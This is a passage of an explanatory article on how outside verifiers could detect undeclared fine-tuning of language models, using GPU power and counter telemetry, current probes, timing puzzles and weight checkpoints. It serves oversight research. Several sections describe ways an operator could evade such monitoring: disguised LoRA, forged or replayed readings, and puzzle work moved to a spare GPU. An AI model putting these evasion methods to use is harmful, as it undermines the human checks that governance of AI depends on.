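# Detecting undeclared fine-tuning from hardware telemetry and weight changes

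## What undeclared fine-tuning is and how the checking problem is set up

Fine-tuning is further training of a machine-learning model that has already gone through a first, much larger round of training. A developer trains an existing language model on a comparatively small set of examples or rewards, which changes how the model behaves. It may follow instructions better, answer questions about a company's products, or stop refusing requests it used to refuse. Fine-tuning is undeclared when an organisation has told an outside party what its computers do and which models it trains, but has left this training out.

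Whether an outside party could detect undeclared fine-tuning is a question in AI verification, a young research field about checking AI developers' claims without having to trust them. The Operator ("prover" in some papers) is the organisation that runs the hardware and makes the claims, the Declaration is its statement, and the Verifier is the outside party.

The Verifier can examine the hardware or the model. Execution telemetry records the power draw, memory use, temperature and timing of chips as they run. Power readings may show that a chip was busy in a way typical of training, but not which model the training produced. A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model at one point in its training, and weight drift is the change between two checkpoints, summarized as a distance or some other statistic. Checkpoints show exactly how a model changed, but the Verifier sees only the copies that the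 Operator hands over, and the Operator can train another copy without handing it over.

### What training does to a model and to a chip

A language model consists of weights, which are numbers arranged in large matrices. To produce text, a chip multiplies the input through these matrices in what engineers call a forward pass. Training adds a backward pass, which computes a gradient for every weight: how much the model's error would rise or fall if that weight went up slightly. Then comes the optimiser step, the moment when the weights actually change. In the simplest version,

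new weight = old weight − η × gradient,

where η, the learning rate, is a small number that the developer picks. Most developers of language models use a method called Adam or a relative of it, which keeps two running averages for every weight (one of the gradient, one of its square) and uses them to scale each change.

Training leaves physical traces. A model with 70 billion weights, at two bytes each, needs 140 gigabytes of memory to answer questions, plus some working space. Training the same model in a common set-up takes about 16 bytes per weight: two for the weight, two for the gradient, and twelve for a more precise copy of the weight and Adam's two averages. That comes to about 1,120 gigabytes before any working space. Training also repeats a cycle in which the chips run the model forward and backward, exchange gradients, and take an optimiser step. Serving a model to users has two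 phases instead. In prefill, the chip reads the whole prompt at once and does a great deal of arithmetic. In decode, it generates the answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time and spends much of its time waiting for data from memory.

What has just been described is full fine-tuning, where every weight may move. Many developers use a cheaper method, low-rank adaptation or LoRA. It leaves the original matrix W alone and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product has the same shape as W. The model then computes with

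W + BA.

If W has 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns, it holds about 67 million weights. With a rank of 16, meaning that B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, the two added matrices together hold about 262,000, or 0.4% as many. Memory for gradients and averages shrinks accordingly. The amount of arithmetic falls by only about a third, because the backward pass still runs through the whole model. LoRA is awkward for a Verifier because the Operator can keep B and A in a separate file, so the model that users talk to changes while the original weights stay identical to the last bit.

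Reinforcement-learning fine-tuning poses another detection problem because part of it is the same work as serving customers. The model writes answers to a set of problems, a program or another model scores them, and the optimiser shifts the weights towards whatever scored well. Writing the answers consists of prefill and decode, as serving does, and can fill most of the running time when the answers are long. Developers often put the writing and the weight updates on separate groups of chips, so a meter on the first group may record activity much like ordinary service.

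### How small a fine-tuning run can be

Suppose an Operator fine-tunes a 70-billion-parameter model on 10 million tokens, say 10,000 examples of 1,000 tokens each. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) contain a standard approximation for the arithmetic in a training run, in floating-point operations or FLOP: six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. Here that gives

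6 × (70 × 10^9) × (10 × 10^6) = 4.2 × 10^18 FLOP.

How long this takes depends on the number of chips, their peak speed and the share of that peak they reach. For the A100, an Nvidia data-centre chip from 2020, the Commission assumes a peak of 300 trillion operations per second. Sixty-four A100s at 40% utilisation perform 7.7 × 10^15 operations per second and finish the job in about nine minutes. If each optimiser step processes 128,000 tokens, the job takes 78 steps, one every seven seconds.

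Governments have so far focused on much larger training runs. US Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 set its reporting threshold at 10^26 FLOP, over 20 million times the compute in this example. Large runs take months and fill buildings, but a nine-minute run on eight servers could start and finish between two readings of an electricity meter.

Small training runs can still be harmful. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) proposed one of the first detailed schemes for monitoring training, based on snapshots of weights in chip memory. The scheme does not cover small-scale training, though Shavit acknowledges that people can do substantial harm by fine-tuning an existing large model. A model's safeguards come largely from fine-tuning, and further fine-tuning can remove them.

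### Who declares, who checks, and how far they trust each other

Shavit treats the Operator as a "covert adversary", a term from cryptography for someone who may gain from breaking a rule but will break it only if they can still look compliant. This is a useful default, though what such an adversary can do depends heavily on who it is.

Checking is hardest when the Operator is a state under an international agreement. The Verifier is then a rival state or an international body, and the Operator may control the building, the staff and the software on the chips. Shavit therefore wanted the scheme to withstand government hacking groups. A developer under domestic regulation has fewer ways to evade checks and more to lose, because the regulator can demand records and impose penalties, and employees can report violations.

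A cloud tenant decides what runs, while the cloud company owns the machines. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, points out that cloud companies already collect chip-hours, chip types, network layout and power draw for billing and fraud detection. The cloud company can therefore help the Verifier a good deal as long as the tenant uses only that company's machines, because its records do not cover chips on the tenant's own premises or time rented from a competitor.

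When a client outsources training, the roles are reversed, with the client as the Verifier and the contractor as the Operator. The client has a legal stake in what training was done because, under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that has a model developed on its behalf and then markets it counts as the provider, with the provider's duties. The client may worry as much about training it paid for and did not get as about training it never ordered.

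In each of these cases, someone also has to trust the instrument. Nvidia's H100 chips already have counters for operations, memory accesses and power, but Ansari considers them the weakest basis for checking a hostile Operator, because they were built for debugging and anyone with access to the firmware can tamper with them. A power meter outside the chip avoids this problem if the Operator can't tamper with the meter or its wires. The Operator also has a legitimate reason to refuse checks that require handing over the weights, and often will, since a frontier model's checkpoints are among the most valuable things a developer owns. The usual compromise is a hash commitment. The Operator gives the Verifier a short fingerprint of the data early on, which lets the Verifier check later whether anyone has altered the data, without having held the data in the meantime.

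### Four things a Verifier has to establish

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper mostly by RAND Corporation researchers, breaks the task into four subgoals. If all four hold, it follows that the Operator has not used large amounts of computing power in breach of the rules.

- 1.A: The declared work really ran. The models and outputs came about in the way the Operator says.
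- 1.B: The declared work is allowed. An Operator can be perfectly honest about training that breaks a rule.
- 2.A: The declared hardware ran nothing else.
- 2.B: There is no undeclared hardware.

Undeclared fine-tuning on known machines is a failure of 2.A, the subgoal that most of the telemetry research addresses. It overlaps with 1.A when the Operator declares a training run but misdescribes it, for instance by leaving out a tenth of the data. Subgoal 2.B concerns machines the Verifier doesn't know about and so can't meter. Finding them takes chip registries, inspections, satellite images and informants. The weights could still help, because if a model that the Operator declared as unchanged turns out to have changed, the Verifier learns that training happened somewhere, even without locating the machines.

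Baker and colleagues add that a system of checks is about as good as its weakest subgoal, because a sensible cheat picks the route with the lowest chance of being caught. They note an exception, since a cheat might spread small violations over several routes. The rule of thumb still matters for fine-tuning, because if sixteen chips in an unregistered room are enough for the job, even an excellent power meter in the registered data centre mostly moves the cheating elsewhere.

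The framework covers only "large-scale" computing, meaning thousands of high-end chips running for several months. Two thousand A100s running for two months at 40% utilisation would perform about 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP, some 300,000 times as much as the example run. The paper's claims do not extend below that scale. Verification methods tend to rely on sampling and approximation, and small violations can be lost in the statistical noise. The four subgoals are therefore still a useful list of what needs to be established about fine-tuning, but the paper's optimism about eventually establishing it does not carry over.

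### Frozen, fine-tuned under a plan, or still in pretraining

What counts as suspicious depends on what the Operator said the model was doing. There are three declared states to keep apart.

In the simplest case, the Operator declares that a model is frozen, meaning that it serves users and nobody trains it. Any change to the weights is then a violation, however small, and so is any LoRA file alongside them. If the hardware has no other declared job, any optimiser step on it is also a violation. The Verifier doesn't need to know how much change is normal, and can check whether a given file has changed by comparing two fingerprints. Fingerprints cannot show whether that file is the one used to serve users, or whether a trained copy exists somewhere else. On the hardware side, the Verifier has to determine whether a workload is training, and a detector fitted to labelled examples for this purpose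 is called a training classifier.

A model may instead be undergoing fine-tuning under a stated plan, with a given dataset, method and number of steps. Training activity and weight changes are then expected, so even a perfect training classifier is no help, because it would only confirm that training is happening. The Verifier has to check whether the training matches the plan, including whether it stopped after the declared number of steps and whether the weights moved about as far as such data would move them. The corresponding hardware test is a signature check, which compares the chips' activity with recordings of the declared work.

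Undeclared training is easiest to hide during pretraining, the first and largest round, because the weights are supposed to change at every step for weeks or months. If a 70-billion-parameter model is to be trained on 15 trillion tokens, ten million extra tokens add one part in 1.5 million, and no power meter is precise enough to detect that. Telemetry can still help show whether the run is roughly the declared size. But the Verifier can test whether the Operator secretly added something to the data only by checking saved weights against the data and code that supposedly produced them.

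The states can also occur one after another on the same machines, or at the same time. If a data centre serves one frozen model and fine-tunes another, its power record will show plenty of legitimate training, and the Verifier has to work out which model was being trained.

### Which rules make fine-tuning declarable

Fine-tuning counts as undeclared only if the Operator had a duty to declare it. Existing rules mostly base that duty on the amount of computing used, and most fine-tuning falls far below their thresholds.

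The EU's AI Act imposes documentation duties on providers of general-purpose AI models. Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a company that modifies someone else's model counts as a provider only if the modification changes the model significantly. The Commission treats using more than a third of the original training compute as an indication of such a change. If the company does not know the original compute and cannot estimate it, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP for models in the "systemic risk" class and a third of 10^23 FLOP for others. The guidelines acknowledge that few modifications may currently qualify, and the Commission's *General FAQ* states that most fine-tuning does not trigger a provider's obligations. For a 70-billion-parameter model pretrained on 15 trillion tokens, a third of the original compute is 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP, or 500,000 example runs.

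The original provider, by contrast, must keep a model's technical documentation up to date throughout its lifecycle, which under the guidelines includes everything the provider does to the model after pretraining starts. In principle, the provider must therefore document its own fine-tuning, and the Commission sets no minimum size in that part of the guidelines. However, providers may estimate training compute within a margin of 30%. For the pretraining run just mentioned, 30% equals the compute of about 450,000 example runs, so an honest compute total would not reveal one. The guidelines are not legally binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them, and its power to fine providers began on 2 August 2026.

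Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that wants a halt to the development of superintelligence, have drafted much stricter rules. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) defines a training run as any process that optimises a model's parameters, explicitly including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. It defines "post-training" as any training after pretraining, plus any training of models that existed before the agreement. The draft prohibits post-training above 10^23 FLOP. From 10^22 FLOP upwards, a party must report the run before it starts, submit code and data for review, wait for written approval from American and Chinese inspectors, and supply checkpoints on request.

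The draft has a separate post-training limit because nobody can recall weights that are already published, but a treaty might keep people from improving those models much. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 existing models that had used more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, and the developers of many had published the weights. The draft requires no report or approval below 10^22 FLOP. It also lets groups of up to 16 H100s stay outside monitored buildings, on the reasoning that such a group would need around a week to reach 10^22 FLOP. That figure assumes the chips run at their peak rate; at 40% utilisation they would need about 18 days. Sixteen H100s would finish the example run in about eleven minutes, if it fit in their memory.

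| Line | FLOP | Example runs that fit under it |
|---|---|---|
| Report before starting, Scher and colleagues | 10^22 | 2,400 |
| Fallback for modifying an ordinary general-purpose model, European Commission | 3.3 × 10^22 | 7,900 |
| Ban on post-training, Scher and colleagues | 10^23 | 24,000 |
| Fallback for modifying a systemic-risk model, European Commission | 3.3 × 10^24 | 790,000 |
| Reporting line of Executive Order 14110 (revoked January 2025) | 10^26 | 24 million |

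Ansari found that the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom all rely on developers' own reports. Even where a rule applies, none of the three has an independent technical means of checking whether a reported figure is right or whether a developer has avoided a threshold by fine-tuning.

So a duty to declare a nine-minute run would have to come from a promise about a particular model rather than an amount of computing. A developer might promise to deploy the same model that evaluators tested. A contractor might promise to train only on the client's data, or a company might promise to pause training.

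### A promise of this kind: OpenAI's pause in August 2026

Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) reported such a promise on 18 August 2026. OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment for two weeks while it tightened security in its research environments. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), the company then kept its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold but went ahead with smaller training runs and evaluations. The Tribune's *OpenAI pauses frontier reinforcement learning* reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the whole field would have to coordinate on safety standards but that the company would act on its own in the meantime.

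During the pause, OpenAI had in effect declared the paused models frozen with respect to reinforcement learning. Checking that from the outside would have been hard even with meters on every rack. The chips stayed busy, because some training continued and evaluating a model involves the same text generation as reinforcement learning. The promise also depended on which models OpenAI *intended* to deploy, which no sensor can measure. A Verifier would have needed checkpoints of the paused models from the start and end of the two weeks, some assurance that no other copies were being trained, and a way to match the training it detected to the runs OpenAI had allowed itself.

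It is unclear whether anyone outside the company checked any of this. The Tribune's account rests on statements by OpenAI and Altman. 刘 (2026), in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, a Chinese-language report for the business outlet Yicai, relays online commenters' complaints that the safety work was close to a black box for outsiders. 刘 also asks how outsiders could tell a pause for safety from a training run that was going badly. There is no particular reason to think that OpenAI broke its word, but outsiders would have had the same public evidence if it had.

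### Detection rate and false-alarm rate

Two numbers describe how well any of these checks works. The detection rate is the share of real violations that set off the alarm, and the false-alarm rate is the share of honest activity that also sets it off. A Verifier who lowers the alarm threshold catches more violations but also accuses more honest Operators. A single accuracy figure doesn't separate the two rates, and it can be high even for a detector that never goes off, because such a detector is right nearly all the time when violations are rare.

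When undeclared fine-tuning is rare, even a detector with a low false-alarm rate can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a Verifier divides a year of telemetry from one cluster into 52,560 ten-minute windows, and the Operator secretly fine-tunes once, inside one window. A detector with a 95% detection rate and a 1% false-alarm rate would produce about 526 false alarms over the year and at most one real one, so any given alarm would have about a 0.2% chance of being genuine. To get down to one false alarm a year, the Verifier would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.002%, and an experiment would need tens of thousands of windows without undeclared fine-tuning to show a rate that low.

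False alarms are somewhat less of a problem because an alarm need not be an accusation. Baker and colleagues describe escalating responses to ambiguous findings, from a request for clarification to focused investigations and then temporary pauses of the hardware. If requesting clarification takes little effort, a Verifier can tolerate a fair number of false alarms, though five hundred a year from one cluster is probably too many.

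Repetition helps the Verifier as well. Useful fine-tuning often takes many attempts, with different data and settings. If each attempt carries only a 10% chance of detection, and the chances are independent, an Operator who makes thirty attempts has about a 96% chance of being caught at least once. A covert adversary might find that risk unacceptable. But assuming independence is optimistic, because an Operator who finds a way to run the job undetected will presumably use it for all thirty attempts. A detection rate that researchers measured on ordinary, undisguised training is also a poor guide to how often the detector would catch that Operator.

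## Experiments that ask whether a GPU is training

Two teams have tested how well a classifier can tell whether a GPU is training a model. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used the counters that Nvidia builds into its chips. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of a single GPU. Both classifiers recognised ordinary training more than 90% of the time but did much worse on one kind of disguised fine-tuning.

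### Why training shows up in a power reading

A backward pass takes about twice as much computation as a forward pass. For each token, the forward pass takes roughly two operations per weight, a multiplication and an addition. The backward pass takes roughly four, because at every layer the chip computes one set of gradients for the weights and another for the layer's inputs, which it uses to compute the gradients for the previous layer. Together, these operations give the factor of six in the European Commission's formula for training compute.

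Rahman and Tajdari conclude that training on a text uses about three times as much energy as reading it, and that an Operator can shift this energy around but cannot avoid using it without giving up the training. That is true, but it only helps a Verifier who knows how many tokens the chip processed. A power meter records watts, not tokens, and a chip that reads 3,000 tokens of customers' prompts uses about as much energy as one that trains on 1,000.

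The forward and backward passes both consist mostly of large matrix multiplications, so they can look alike on a power trace. Gargiulo and Kulp found that the optimiser step distinguishes training most clearly. During this step, the current drops briefly and its remaining fluctuations are mostly slow.

They expect that the drop occurs because memory speed limits the optimiser step, and rough arithmetic supports this. With Adam and the 16-bytes-per-weight set-up described earlier, the chip reads and writes about 28 bytes and performs perhaps a dozen operations for each weight. The matrix units of an H200, the Nvidia data-centre chip they used, can perform around 200 operations in the time it takes to move one byte. Most of the chip's arithmetic hardware is therefore idle until the step ends.

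### Why a fixed rule does not work

A Verifier might try to distinguish training from decode with a simple threshold instead of machine learning. An obvious candidate for the measurement is arithmetic intensity, the number of operations a chip performs for each byte it moves to or from memory, which is high for training and low for decode.

The problem is that arithmetic intensity mainly depends on how many tokens the chip handles at once. Suppose a layer has a square matrix with d rows, stored at two bytes per weight, and the chip multiplies n tokens through it. The chip performs 2nd² operations. It moves 2d² bytes of weights and 4nd bytes of inputs and outputs, so

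arithmetic intensity = 2nd² / (2d² + 4nd) = nd / (d + 2n).

With d = 8,192, generating one token for one user takes about 1 operation per byte. Reading a 1,000-token prompt takes about 800, as does the forward pass of a training step on 1,000 tokens. Computing gradients afterward changes this ratio only slightly.

Rahman and Tajdari checked this on an H100 with 286 configurations that involved no training, including image-recognition networks and language models in both prefill and decode. Of these, 101 (35.3%) fell within the range for training. Prefill in 32-bit precision matched training almost exactly, while memory traffic kept decode's intensity low. The researchers deliberately chose difficult cases, so 35.3% is not an estimate of how often the rule would fail in a real data centre. But every prompt sent to a language model involves prefill, so arithmetic intensity can't be used as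 a test on its own.

### Nine counters, read once a second

Changes in several hardware readings over time may reveal whether a GPU is training even when a single reading cannot. Rahman and Tajdari used nine readings from Nvidia's management library, NVML: how busy the processor and the memory are, how much memory is in use, power draw, temperature, two clock speeds, and the traffic in each direction between the GPU and the rest of the computer. None of these readings contains weights or training data. Collecting them once a second does not measurably slow the GPU, whereas an earlier monitoring system built on Nvidia's detailed profiling tool added 1,200% to 5,300% to the running time.

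The researchers recorded 1,404 runs, averaging just under three minutes each, on nine types of GPU ranging from a laptop chip to the B200. Of these, 867 were training runs, 352 were inference runs (a trained model answering queries or classifying images) and 185 were others, such as physics simulations, cryptocurrency mining, video rendering and idle chips. Almost half of the training runs were disguised, and only 42 were ordinary LoRA.

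They cut each run into overlapping windows, 30 seconds long in the main test, and computed 166 features per window. These include the average and spread of each signal, how well a reading predicts the reading a few seconds later, and whether power rises and falls in a regular cycle. They then used two random forests, which are collections of decision trees that are each fitted to a different random sample of the data and vote on the answer. The first classifies each window as machine learning or other work, and the second classifies the machine learning windows as training or inference. This second forest uses only ratios and patterns over time, not absolute levels, so it cannot memorise how many watts a particular GPU draws during training.

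The classifier classified 98.2% of windows correctly. It detected 98.9% of the training windows and raised a false alarm on 3.06% of the others. Shortening the windows to five seconds made almost no difference.

For this test the researchers kept all windows from one run together, but the same program could still appear in the fitting data through another run. In a stricter test on undisguised workloads only, they left each workload out of the fitting data in turn, and accuracy was 97.6%. A classifier fitted to eight types of GPU and applied to a ninth was right at least 99% of the time, also on undisguised workloads. A Verifier could therefore collect examples on its own chips instead of the Operator's. The variety of chips matters, though, because classifiers fitted to a single consumer GPU often scored below 50% on data-centre GPUs.

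All of these experiments ran on single machines with at most eight GPUs. Rahman and Tajdari also say they did not test serving many users at once, which is a significant gap because that is what most inference hardware does.

### A probe around the power cable

Gargiulo and Kulp used a Rogowski coil, a loop that fits around a cable and picks up the changing magnetic field of the current inside. It needs no software on the GPU and no electrical contact. Because it detects only changes in current, it can't measure the chip's average power draw, but it responds very quickly. They recorded an H200 for five seconds at a time, taking ten million samples a second.

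The researchers made 930 recordings of ordinary work. For each of 17 openly available language models with 4 to 21 billion weights, they made ten recordings each of inference, full fine-tuning, LoRA, and fine-tuning with gradient accumulation, where the chip adds up gradients over several batches before each optimiser step. The other 250 recordings cover 25 workloads unrelated to AI. As in the NVML study, two random forests classify the recordings. They use 30 features that mostly describe how the current's fluctuations are spread across frequencies.

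On models left out of the fitting data, the classifier sorted recordings into training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, compared with 55% for always guessing "training". Nearly all the useful signal lay below 20 kilohertz, and accuracy was still about 95% when the researchers kept only one in every 256 samples. A Verifier could therefore use much cheaper equipment.

The 97% result was obtained under two conditions. First, the models in the inference recordings only read prompts and never generated an answer. This made the task harder in one way, because prefill resembles training more than decode does, but it also means the classifier was not tested on decode, which is half of what a language-model service does. Second, the researchers ensured that every training recording contained at least one complete optimiser step. In the nine-minute run worked out earlier, a step came only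 every seven seconds, so many five-second recordings would miss it. A Verifier would want to record continuously, or at least for longer than one training step.

All the AI training in these recordings is further training of existing models, so the results apply directly to fine-tuning. However, the classifier detects only whether the chip is training. Pretraining repeats the same forward pass, backward pass and optimiser step, so the trace does not show whether the model was new or already trained. Neither study's training workloads include reinforcement learning, the kind of fine-tuning that most resembles serving.

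A smaller single-GPU experiment, *Can GPU Telemetry Verify LLM Training?*, also found that the pattern carries over from one language model to another. A detector fitted only to power readings from the training of Llama models classified Qwen training as similar and inference as different. Training of BERT, an older kind of language model, fell near the boundary between similar and different, so the pattern seems to depend partly on the type of model.

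### Why LoRA is the hardest case

Ordinary LoRA does not seem hard to detect. A third of the training recordings in Gargiulo and Kulp were LoRA, and their basic classifier detected 94% to 100% of training overall. Detection is harder when the Operator tries to hide it. Both teams fitted classifiers to some disguises and tested them on another that was left out of the fitting data. Disguised LoRA had the lowest detection rates, at 42.6% with the NVML counters and between 48% and 88% with the current probe.

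The other disguises worked less well. Rahman and Tajdari tried 20 families of disguise, and average detection across all of them in the same test was 92.2%, or 95.2% without the cases in which the evader had studied the classifier's internals. (Gargiulo and Kulp quote this average as 98.2%, which is the accuracy from the main test.) But the worst case matters most, because LoRA is a common way to fine-tune a model and takes little compute, so an Operator hiding fine-tuning would probably choose it anyway.

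LoRA shortens the dip in current because the optimiser updates only the small added matrices, so the chip has far less data to load and write back. In the disguised LoRA recordings, the optimiser step took up about 50 milliseconds, or 1% of the five seconds. The backward pass still runs through the whole model, but as explained above, it is less distinctive. A classifier that computes its features over a whole recording averages those 50 milliseconds with everything else, so they barely change the result.

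Gargiulo and Kulp therefore added a rule that searches for the dip itself. They smooth the current over 20 milliseconds and compute

dip depth = 1 − (lowest smoothed current / median current).

During steady forward and backward passes, this value stays close to 0. In the disguised LoRA recordings it was typically around 0.68, meaning the current fell to about a third of its usual level. An idle moment can also cause a dip, so the rule also requires the fluctuations during the dip to be mostly low-frequency, as they are in an optimiser step. If both conditions hold for a recording that the classifier labelled as inference, the rule changes the label to training. With this rule, detection of disguised LoRA rose to 98–100%.

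The researchers set the rule's threshold so that the rule added no false alarms on their own recordings. When they set the threshold on some of the recordings and tested it on the rest, the rule added 2.5 percentage points to the false-alarm rate of the version that reached 98%. They did not test an evader who knew about the rule.

The disguises tested with the probe also slowed training by 28% to 69% compared with full fine-tuning of the same model. Rahman and Tajdari argue that such slowdowns make evasion uneconomic at the scale of frontier training, which seems right when a run already occupies thousands of chips for months. The argument is much weaker for fine-tuning, because even with a 69% slowdown, the nine-minute run would take only about half an hour.

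### The same classifier on someone else's recordings

A Verifier would have to use a classifier on workloads that its makers never recorded. Gargiulo and Kulp published their fitted forests, and *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tests two of them on new recordings from the same type of GPU.

The forest fitted to both ordinary and disguised examples detected all three runs that mixed training with serving, but it also labelled every window of honest prefill as training. The forest fitted only to ordinary examples mislabelled 2.4% of the prefill but missed one of the mixed runs completely. A Verifier could not have predicted from the forests themselves which of these results to expect.

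The test was demanding because Kimpson used a model with 168 million weights, at least 20 times smaller than any in the original study, and sampled the current about 50 times more slowly. The prefill data came from one run of about 15 minutes. Still, a data centre will run many models that differ from the ones used to fit a detector, and Kimpson takes the result as a reason to fit the detector to the declared work instead. At the very least, a false-alarm rate measured on one set of workloads may be a poor guide to the rate on another.

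### From 98% accuracy to mostly false alarms

Suppose the false-alarm rate from the NVML study did carry over, and a Verifier collects 10,000 windows of 30 seconds each. That is about three and a half days on one GPU. The Operator secretly trains for five minutes, which fills ten windows. With a detection rate of 98.9% and a false-alarm rate of 3.06%, the Verifier should expect roughly this:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
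|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Other work | 306 | 9,684 | 9,990 |

Only about 3% of the alarms are real. Yet Rahman and Tajdari report a precision of 97.39%, precision being the share of alarms that are real. Both figures are correct, and the difference lies entirely in how common training is. If a share p of all windows contains training, d is the detection rate and f is the false-alarm rate, then

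precision = dp / (dp + f(1 − p)).

The reported rates are consistent with each other if a little over half of the test windows contained training. That is a sensible mix for fitting a classifier. But in a data centre that has declared no training, p, the share of windows that contain training, should be close to zero, and false alarms would outnumber correct ones.

For half of the alarms in this example to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.1%. Neither study is large enough to show a rate that low. Even if a detector raised no alarms on Gargiulo and Kulp's 420 recordings without training, its true false-alarm rate could be as high as 0.7%, which would mean 70 false alarms in this example. The 2.5 percentage points that their dip rule adds to the false-alarm rate would mean about 250 more.

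One way to reduce false alarms is to react only when several windows in a row set off the detector. Five minutes of training produces ten consecutive windows, so the Verifier would lose little by waiting. This works well if false alarms are scattered at random, but not if they cluster in particular runs. The 3.06% false alarm rate might come from occasional odd moments in many honest runs, or from a dozen or two of the 537 runs without training that resemble training throughout. In the second case, waiting for more windows would not prevent the false alarms. Kimpson's prefill result is an example of clustering, since every window of the run was misclassified.

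The Verifier can also raise the classifier's threshold to reduce false alarms. Rahman and Tajdari suggest that regulators lower it instead, because they think regulators would accept more false alarms in order to catch every training run. That might suit a regulator who can resolve an alarm by checking a job log, but it is unlikely to suit one who has to send an inspector three hundred times in half a week for a single GPU.

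### What on-chip counters need before a Verifier can trust them

In the experiments described so far, the readings were genuine. NVML readings pass through software on the host, the computer that contains the GPU. An Operator who controls that software can invent readings or, as Gargiulo and Kulp point out, replay readings from permitted work while something else runs, and improving the classifier does not help against this.

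How serious this is depends on who the Operator is. If the Operator is a cloud tenant, the cloud company controls the host and can read the counters without the tenant's involvement, so the classifier could be useful with existing equipment. If the Operator owns the machines, Rahman and Tajdari list three things the hardware would have to provide.

- A protected way to read the counters, either inside a sealed-off part of the GPU's firmware or through firmware that the Verifier can confirm is unmodified.
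- Signed readings, with a key that is built into the hardware. Each reading must also include a fresh random number from the Verifier, so that the Operator cannot send an old recording again.
- Proof that the monitoring program is the right one. Otherwise the Operator could swap in a version that labels everything as inference.

Even the H100 has no sealed log of its own activity, according to Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*. Chipmakers sell processors with secure enclaves, which are meant to protect code and data from the rest of the machine, but researchers have broken into several of them. Nvidia explicitly excludes advanced physical attacks from what its own version protects against, and an Operator who owns the building has plenty of time to attempt them.

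A separate power meter can expose crudely forged GPU telemetry. On one desktop computer, Rahman and Tajdari compared the power the GPU reported with the power a smart plug measured at the wall. For ordinary work, the wall reading rose by 0.97 watts for every watt the GPU reported, with a typical error of 38 watts. This comparison would reveal a GPU that reports being idle while drawing several hundred watts, but not one that reports inference while training at the same power.

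A follow-up project by Rahman moves from the GPU's own readings to physical sensors because telemetry could be spoofed, according to *adversarially robust workload classification using hardware sensors*, a page on the research-funding website Manifund. A probe that belongs to the Verifier avoids that risk, but someone has to install it, protect it from tampering and probably keep an inspector on site. The published results also cover only one probe on one GPU. A meter for a whole building would need far less equipment, and *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tests that idea in simulation.

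### Puzzles for a GPU that nobody trusts

Monfared and colleagues start from the worst case, in which the Verifier can trust neither the host nor the GPU and has no sensor in the building. The Verifier can still send the GPU a puzzle, check the answer and measure how long it took. If other work is competing for the same part of the chip, the answer comes late. They built four probes that work this way.

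- A hash search. The GPU tries inputs until one produces a sufficiently small output from a scrambling function that needs a lot of memory. This loads the general-purpose cores and the memory. Solving times vary a great deal because success is a matter of luck, so the Verifier needs many rounds.
- A chain of squarings of very large numbers, where each step needs the result of the step before. More cores do not speed up a chain, so the timing is much steadier.
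- Multiplication of large matrices, which uses the same specialised units as AI work.
- A memory test. The Verifier fills much of the GPU's memory with random data and, at unpredictable moments, asks for a calculation that has to read that data.

Checking an answer must take much less computation than producing it. In the matrix puzzle, the GPU returns C as its answer for A times B. The Verifier picks a random vector r and checks whether A(Br) equals Cr, which requires only matrix-vector products. For matrices with 32,768 rows, five rounds take about 2,000 times less computation than the multiplication itself, and a wrong answer passes all five at most one time in 32.

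In the experiments, all four probes slowed down when a language model was running on the same GPU, and larger models generally caused longer delays. The memory test gave the clearest signal. With 60 gigabytes of random data on an H100, the response took over 350 milliseconds longer when the data had moved to the host's memory. A 72-billion-parameter model could not fit beside the data and pushed part of it out, which made the response detectably slower. The memory test hardly slowed legitimate work, while the other three probes ran continuously and took a noticeable share of the GPU's power and time.

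However, it would leave only 20 of an H100's 80 gigabytes of memory for declared work, too little for many of the models that companies want to serve. Full fine-tuning takes 16 bytes per weight, so it wouldn't fit in 20 gigabytes for models much above one billion weights. But a model with eight billion weights needs only 16 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, so a small LoRA run might still fit.

The experiments do not show that these probes can detect training, although Rahman and Tajdari describe them that way. The language models running beside the probes were answering prompts, not training. Monfared and colleagues set no formal thresholds and report no detection or false-alarm rates. The probes can reveal whether a different model of GPU did the calculation, because rounding errors differ between designs, but not whether a second GPU of the same model did it. An Operator could therefore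 run the probes' calculations on a spare GPU of the same model while the first one trains.

For now, the probes measure how busy a GPU is. If the Operator has declared the GPU idle, a late answer is good evidence that something undeclared is running. But late answers are normal for a GPU declared to be serving customers, so the probes cannot show whether it is also fine-tuning a model.

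## Experiments that ask whether a GPU is doing what was declared

A training classifier has to recognise every form that training might take, including forms its makers never recorded. A signature check instead compares the hardware's activity with recordings of the declared work, so the Verifier needs to know what all the honest work looks like, but not what secret training looks like.

The two detectors can give different results for the same chip. If a GPU declared to be serving customers is actually mining cryptocurrency, a signature check should flag it, but even a perfect training classifier would not, because mining is not training.

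The main experiment on this idea is Kimpson's study of the current a GPU draws. Kimpson found no earlier experiment that tested a signature check based on measurements taken outside the chip.

### Why compare a chip with its own past

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes two ways to identify what chips are doing from coarse measurements such as power draw and network traffic. In the default approach, the Verifier runs many kinds of work on its own chips, trains a classifier on the labelled measurements, and applies it to measurements from the Operator's chips.

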